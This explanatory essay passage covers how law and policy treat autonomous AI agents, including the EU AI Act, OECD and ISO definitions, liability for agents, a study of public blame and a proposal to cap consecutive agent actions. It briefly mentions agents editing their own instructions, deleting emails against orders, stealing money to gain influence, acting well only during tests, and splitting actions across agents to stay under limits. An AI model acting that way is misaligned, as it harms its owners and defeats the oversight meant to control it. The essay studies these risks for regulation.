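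As of April, the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that a January department memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgment. In April, the Congressional Research Service still listed such judgment as a requirement of the directive. If the department changes the directive, it has to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days but doesn't need their approval.

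## The EU AI Act and the regulation of AI agents

The European Union's AI Act is a statute, so changing its definitions takes new legislation, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. The Act came into force in August 2024 and mostly regulates what it calls AI systems. *Article 3*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

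### How little independence the Act requires

Recital 12 of the AI Act, in the explanatory text before the articles, says that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set this minimum very low. A system meets it if it can produce an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified, even if a person has to supply every input.

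A translation program, for example, meets the condition because the user does not dictate the translation. This holds even though the program does nothing until someone pastes in a sentence, and the user may check every word of the result. A crane that moves only as its driver moves the levers would not meet the condition.

The requirement that a system infer excludes far more than the requirement that it have some autonomy. A thermostat is presumably independent enough, since nobody operates the switch, but the Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission also excludes some programs that learn very simply, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The vacuum cleaner that keeps a running average of dirty evenings would probably be excluded for the same reason, although Russell and Norvig would call it more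 autonomous with every evening it observes.

The guidelines are hard to apply to borderline cases. They exclude a chess program that searches ahead and judges positions by hand-written rules, but include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which reason from rules that doctors supplied. People wrote down the relevant knowledge in both cases, and the guidelines list searching among the ways knowledge-based AI can reason. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide such cases.

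### Why learning after deployment is optional

In the Act, "adaptiveness" means that a system can change its behaviour by learning while in use. The European Commission explains that the word "may" in the definition of an AI system makes adaptiveness optional. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails before its release and never learns again is still an AI system.

The Act does not require a system to keep learning after release. This is sensible for a law, because otherwise a company could avoid the Act by freezing its model before selling it. But the Act therefore uses "autonomy" quite differently from Russell and Norvig, who made learning from experience the test. In the Act, learning before release helps to show that a system can infer.

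### What the Act does with degrees of autonomy

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels" of autonomy but doesn't specify them, as the scale for automated driving does. A spam filter and an agent that pays a company's bills overnight both satisfy the definition, and it gives no way to rank them.

Legal duties under the EU AI Act depend mainly on how a system is used. The Act prohibits some practices, imposes strict requirements on high-risk uses and requires transparency in certain other cases. The European Commission says the Act will impose no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems.

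The guidelines call the degree of autonomy "an important consideration" for a provider planning human oversight, and they warn that systems working with little human intervention in high-risk areas may bring additional risks. They do not specify how to measure autonomy or how much oversight a given degree requires. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could therefore reach different conclusions about the software's autonomy, depending on whether the company looks at how involved the user is or how much of the work the software does.

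The guidelines usefully distinguish recommendations from decisions. Software that suggests a candidate to a recruiter makes a recommendation, but its suggestions become decisions if the employer applies them automatically. The employer can make this change without altering the software.

### The OECD and the ISO standard

The AI Act says its definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. The OECD, whose definition is similar, describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated autonomy to it. The OECD's concept of autonomy thus includes both learning and acting, whereas the Act separates them. The OECD also holds that an AI system's objectives always trace back to a person who started its development, though the system may develop sub-objectives of its own. The OECD therefore does not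 expect an autonomous system to have chosen its final goal.

The OECD removed the phrase "operate with varying levels" from its definition because readers might think that a single system's autonomy changes over time, but the EU kept the phrase. The interpretation the OECD wanted to avoid is often accurate for AI agents, since a programmer can make a coding agent more autonomous by switching off the approval step.

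The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, requires much more. Under its definition, as quoted by bidt, a Bavarian institute for research on digital transformation, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended field of use without outside intervention or supervision. The part about goals is close to Totschnig's idea of full autonomy. The Commission's guidelines cite this standard when they explain inference, but not when they explain autonomy.

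The coding agent that repaired the bicycle shop's website is autonomous enough for the Act because nobody specified the repair. It is not autonomous under the ISO standard, because it cannot replace the goal of repairing the website with another goal or change its intended use from coding to something else, such as accounting.

| System | Enough autonomy for the Act | An AI system under the Act | Autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989 |
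|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | probably | no | no |
| Trained spam filter | yes | yes | no |
| Coding agent that repairs what it is told to repair | yes | yes | no |
| AI agent that can replace its assigned goal without oversight | yes | yes | yes |

The ISO definition is harder to apply to an agent that can edit its own standing instructions, as the OpenClaw agents could. Such an agent might give itself a new task and keep it. Whether this modifies its goal depends on whether the task still serves what its owner asked for. Similarly, an agent that deletes its owner's emails against instructions may have gone beyond its intended domain of use without changing it.

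EU law has a separate definition for mobile machinery, which is autonomous if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. bidt objects that a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions failed, when it would be more natural to say that it had stopped being safe. For example, a driverless tractor with broken brakes would no longer count as autonomous, even if it was still driving itself.

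### Who answers for an agent's actions

Calling an agent autonomous does not settle who is responsible for what it does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine this problem in British and European regulation. They use "full autonomy" for AI that can make and carry out decisions without human approval. In their account, only the user has goal autonomy, while the agent has solution autonomy. Microsoft funded the research, though the paper's conclusions would place more duties on AI suppliers.

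Solution autonomy is enough to cause difficulties because regulation usually relies on a business being able to foresee and control the risks of its work, and a user who chooses only the goal may not foresee how the agent will pursue it. Employers have always had to answer for employees, who also choose their own means, but Reed and colleagues argue that agents are less predictable. An agent may confuse correlation with cause or accept risks its user would not, and the reasons it gives for a decision may have little to do with how it made the decision.

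The knowledge needed to prevent harm is also spread among several companies. One company develops the model, others adapt it for an industry, and the user puts it to work. The developer may know the model's weaknesses but not what the user will do with it, and the user may never hear about those weaknesses. Reed and colleagues adopt the view of legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that a party must have knowledge and control at the same time to be properly accountable.

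The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for the results.

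The AI Act gives users of high-risk systems their own duties, such as following the developer's instructions, arranging competent oversight, and suspending the system when they have reason to think it poses a risk. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these duties concern the user's procedures, so a company can fulfil them all and still cause harm. They wrote in July that the regulators they reviewed had produced only research papers and consultations on guidance for autonomous AI, citing the British regulators for data protection, communications and finance.

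### A savings agent under British financial rules

An invented case shows what their proposals would change. A small British investment firm tells an agent to earn its customers more interest on their savings. The agent moves a retired woman's £40,000 into a high-interest account that doesn't allow withdrawals for five years. A month later, her roof starts to leak, and she can't use the money to repair it.

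The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to achieve certain outcomes for their customers, and some senior staff are personally responsible for this. In theory, it does not matter why a firm failed to achieve them. The FCA has suggested it is unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence, though its Mills Review of 2026 left the question to a future reform of liability law.

Reed and colleagues argue that the duty is weaker in practice. Regulators often state or imply that a firm which followed their guidance need only prevent the failure from happening again. The investment firm may therefore have to show little more than that it took great care. It also has an incentive to avoid detailed monitoring, which produces evidence that it knew about a problem.

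Reed and colleagues would first bring suppliers into the regulatory system. When firms outsource important IT work, the FCA already requires them to make suppliers disclose certain problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to their data and premises. Under a similar contract for agents, the investment firm might have learned from its supplier that its model tended to ignore customers' need for ready cash. AI suppliers will probably resist such terms, since they can't predict everything an agent will do either.

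Since 2025, the British Treasury has also been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year and take part in crisis simulations. These requirements would be useful if thousands of agents built on one model moved their customers' savings out of the same bank on the same afternoon, but not if an agent failed a single customer.

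Their proposed standard for decisions is more relevant to her. It would require an agent to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation, much as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act compares driverless vehicles with careful and competent human drivers. A competent adviser would have asked whether she might need the money. A court applying this standard could hear from other advisers and would not have to understand how the agent works internally.

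They also want supervisors to monitor agents' actions in real time and have the authority to suspend them where necessary. People could not do this monitoring by hand, so other AI systems would do most of it. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA develop such a system. It might detect the first few locked accounts before the agent opened hundreds more.

The human standard is hard to reconcile with Reed and colleagues' argument that agents are not like employees. They say firms accept the risk that an employee may go rogue and will have to accept the same risk with AI. But a bad adviser harms only their own customers, while a firm may use the same agent for every customer. An agent could make fewer mistakes than the average adviser and still make them all on the same day. Monitoring systems may also miss those mistakes if they depend on a similar model.

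### Whom people blame

Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so it matters how people's judgements change when a machine is more autonomous. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with a story in which an AI takes money by hacking bank accounts. Each of 159 participants in Britain and the United States read one of three versions. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the user told it only to make money. In the third, the user gave neither instruction, and the AI decided that it wanted more influence and stole money to get it.

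Participants rated how far the user and the AI each caused the loss, and how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100:

| What the AI chose | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants judged the AI a much greater cause when it chose the means (solution autonomy). Their ratings did not change significantly when it also chose the goal (goal autonomy), though philosophers often consider goal autonomy more important.

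However, the user's behaviour changed along with the AI's autonomy, from ordering a crime in the first version to making an innocent request in the second. Participants may have been responding to the user's guilt as much as to the AI's autonomy. The reported group sizes also add up to 162, three more than the number recruited, but this discrepancy could hardly explain differences of 20 or 30 points.

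In a follow-up experiment with the roles swapped, an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack accounts. Participants gave the person a causal rating above 92 and the AI one below 28. A human user who had given an AI the same innocent instruction was rated 51. People therefore seem to hold users partly responsible for what an AI does on its own, though they largely excuse an AI for what a person does.

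Carro and Lagnado also added the developer to the story. When the developer had failed to run security tests, participants considered it about as much a cause as the AI that stole the money. Ratings for the user fell, while those for the AI stayed about the same. This gives some support, at least in public opinion, to Reed and colleagues' wish to involve suppliers.

In another version, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating as a cause dropped from 51 to 25, although the user had given the same innocent instruction. A lawyer defending a user could presumably get a similar effect by describing the AI as separate components. But the participants were reading short fictional stories online, while a court would hear evidence and apply legal rules.

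### Limiting how far an agent can go alone

Besides assigning blame after an agent causes harm, regulators could limit what agents are allowed to do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes restricting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is mainly concerned with catastrophes that threaten humanity. He argues that designers can exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, but that a long series of harmless actions may still lead to disaster.

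In its simplest form, his rule extends the limit one action at a time. If enough evidence shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry a *very* low risk, the agent may take up to T actions on its own. It must then stop, or continue only under careful human supervision. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how long it may act alone, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

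Suppose a bicycle shop's agent can look up an order, refund up to €50 or email a customer. After months of trouble-free runs of up to four actions, the regulator allows it to take five before it must consult the owner. At worst, it could make five refunds between consultations, which would cost €250. Without a limit, an agent that made one refund a minute for a 60-hour weekend could give away €180,000.

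The rule can also count only actions that have a tangible effect on the world, as Osogami suggests. If looking up an order doesn't count, the agent in the example has used only three of its five actions and may continue.

But the evidence quickly becomes hard to obtain as sequences get longer. With three possible actions, there are 81 sequences of four actions, which the shop could test one by one, and about 3.5 billion sequences of 20. A developer would then have to rely on the sequences the agent had already followed, and Osogami himself warns that an advanced agent might behave well only during tests or until a certain date.

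The result also depends on what counts as one action. If the shop's agent can write and run a program, a single action could refund every customer the shop has ever had. Osogami considers an agent not ready for use if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure each one is safe. This standard would rule out many coding agents with free use of a computer, which Mitchell and colleagues would also forbid.

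### Counting actions or counting computation

Osogami presents his rule as an addition to limits based on computing power. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems, and presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this number is

training calculations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion such values, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

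This number does not measure what people let the model do. Llama would be above the threshold whether the shop's agent stopped after five actions or worked all weekend, and a smaller model could be below it and still empty the shop's account. Training also explains less of an agent's ability than it used to, because agents can now improve their answers by doing more computation while they work on a task. Osogami considers limiting that computation too, but objects that an agent may save its results and reuse them later, which makes it unclear where one run ends and the next begins.

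Computing power is still the better measure for some dangers. If a large model explains in one reply how to make a poison, it has taken a single action, and Osogami lists generating a document among the actions that would normally be acceptable. A developer can also estimate training computation before releasing a model, whereas a limit on the number of actions would have to be set for each type of agent and probably reset whenever the agent got a new tool.

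Counting actions also requires deciding where a run ends. The shop's agent could take five actions and leave a note for a second agent, which takes five more. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, so the two agents would break the rule. He has no solution for agents that work together by chance. If ten shops' agents each send four refunds to the same swindler, none of the agents reaches its limit.
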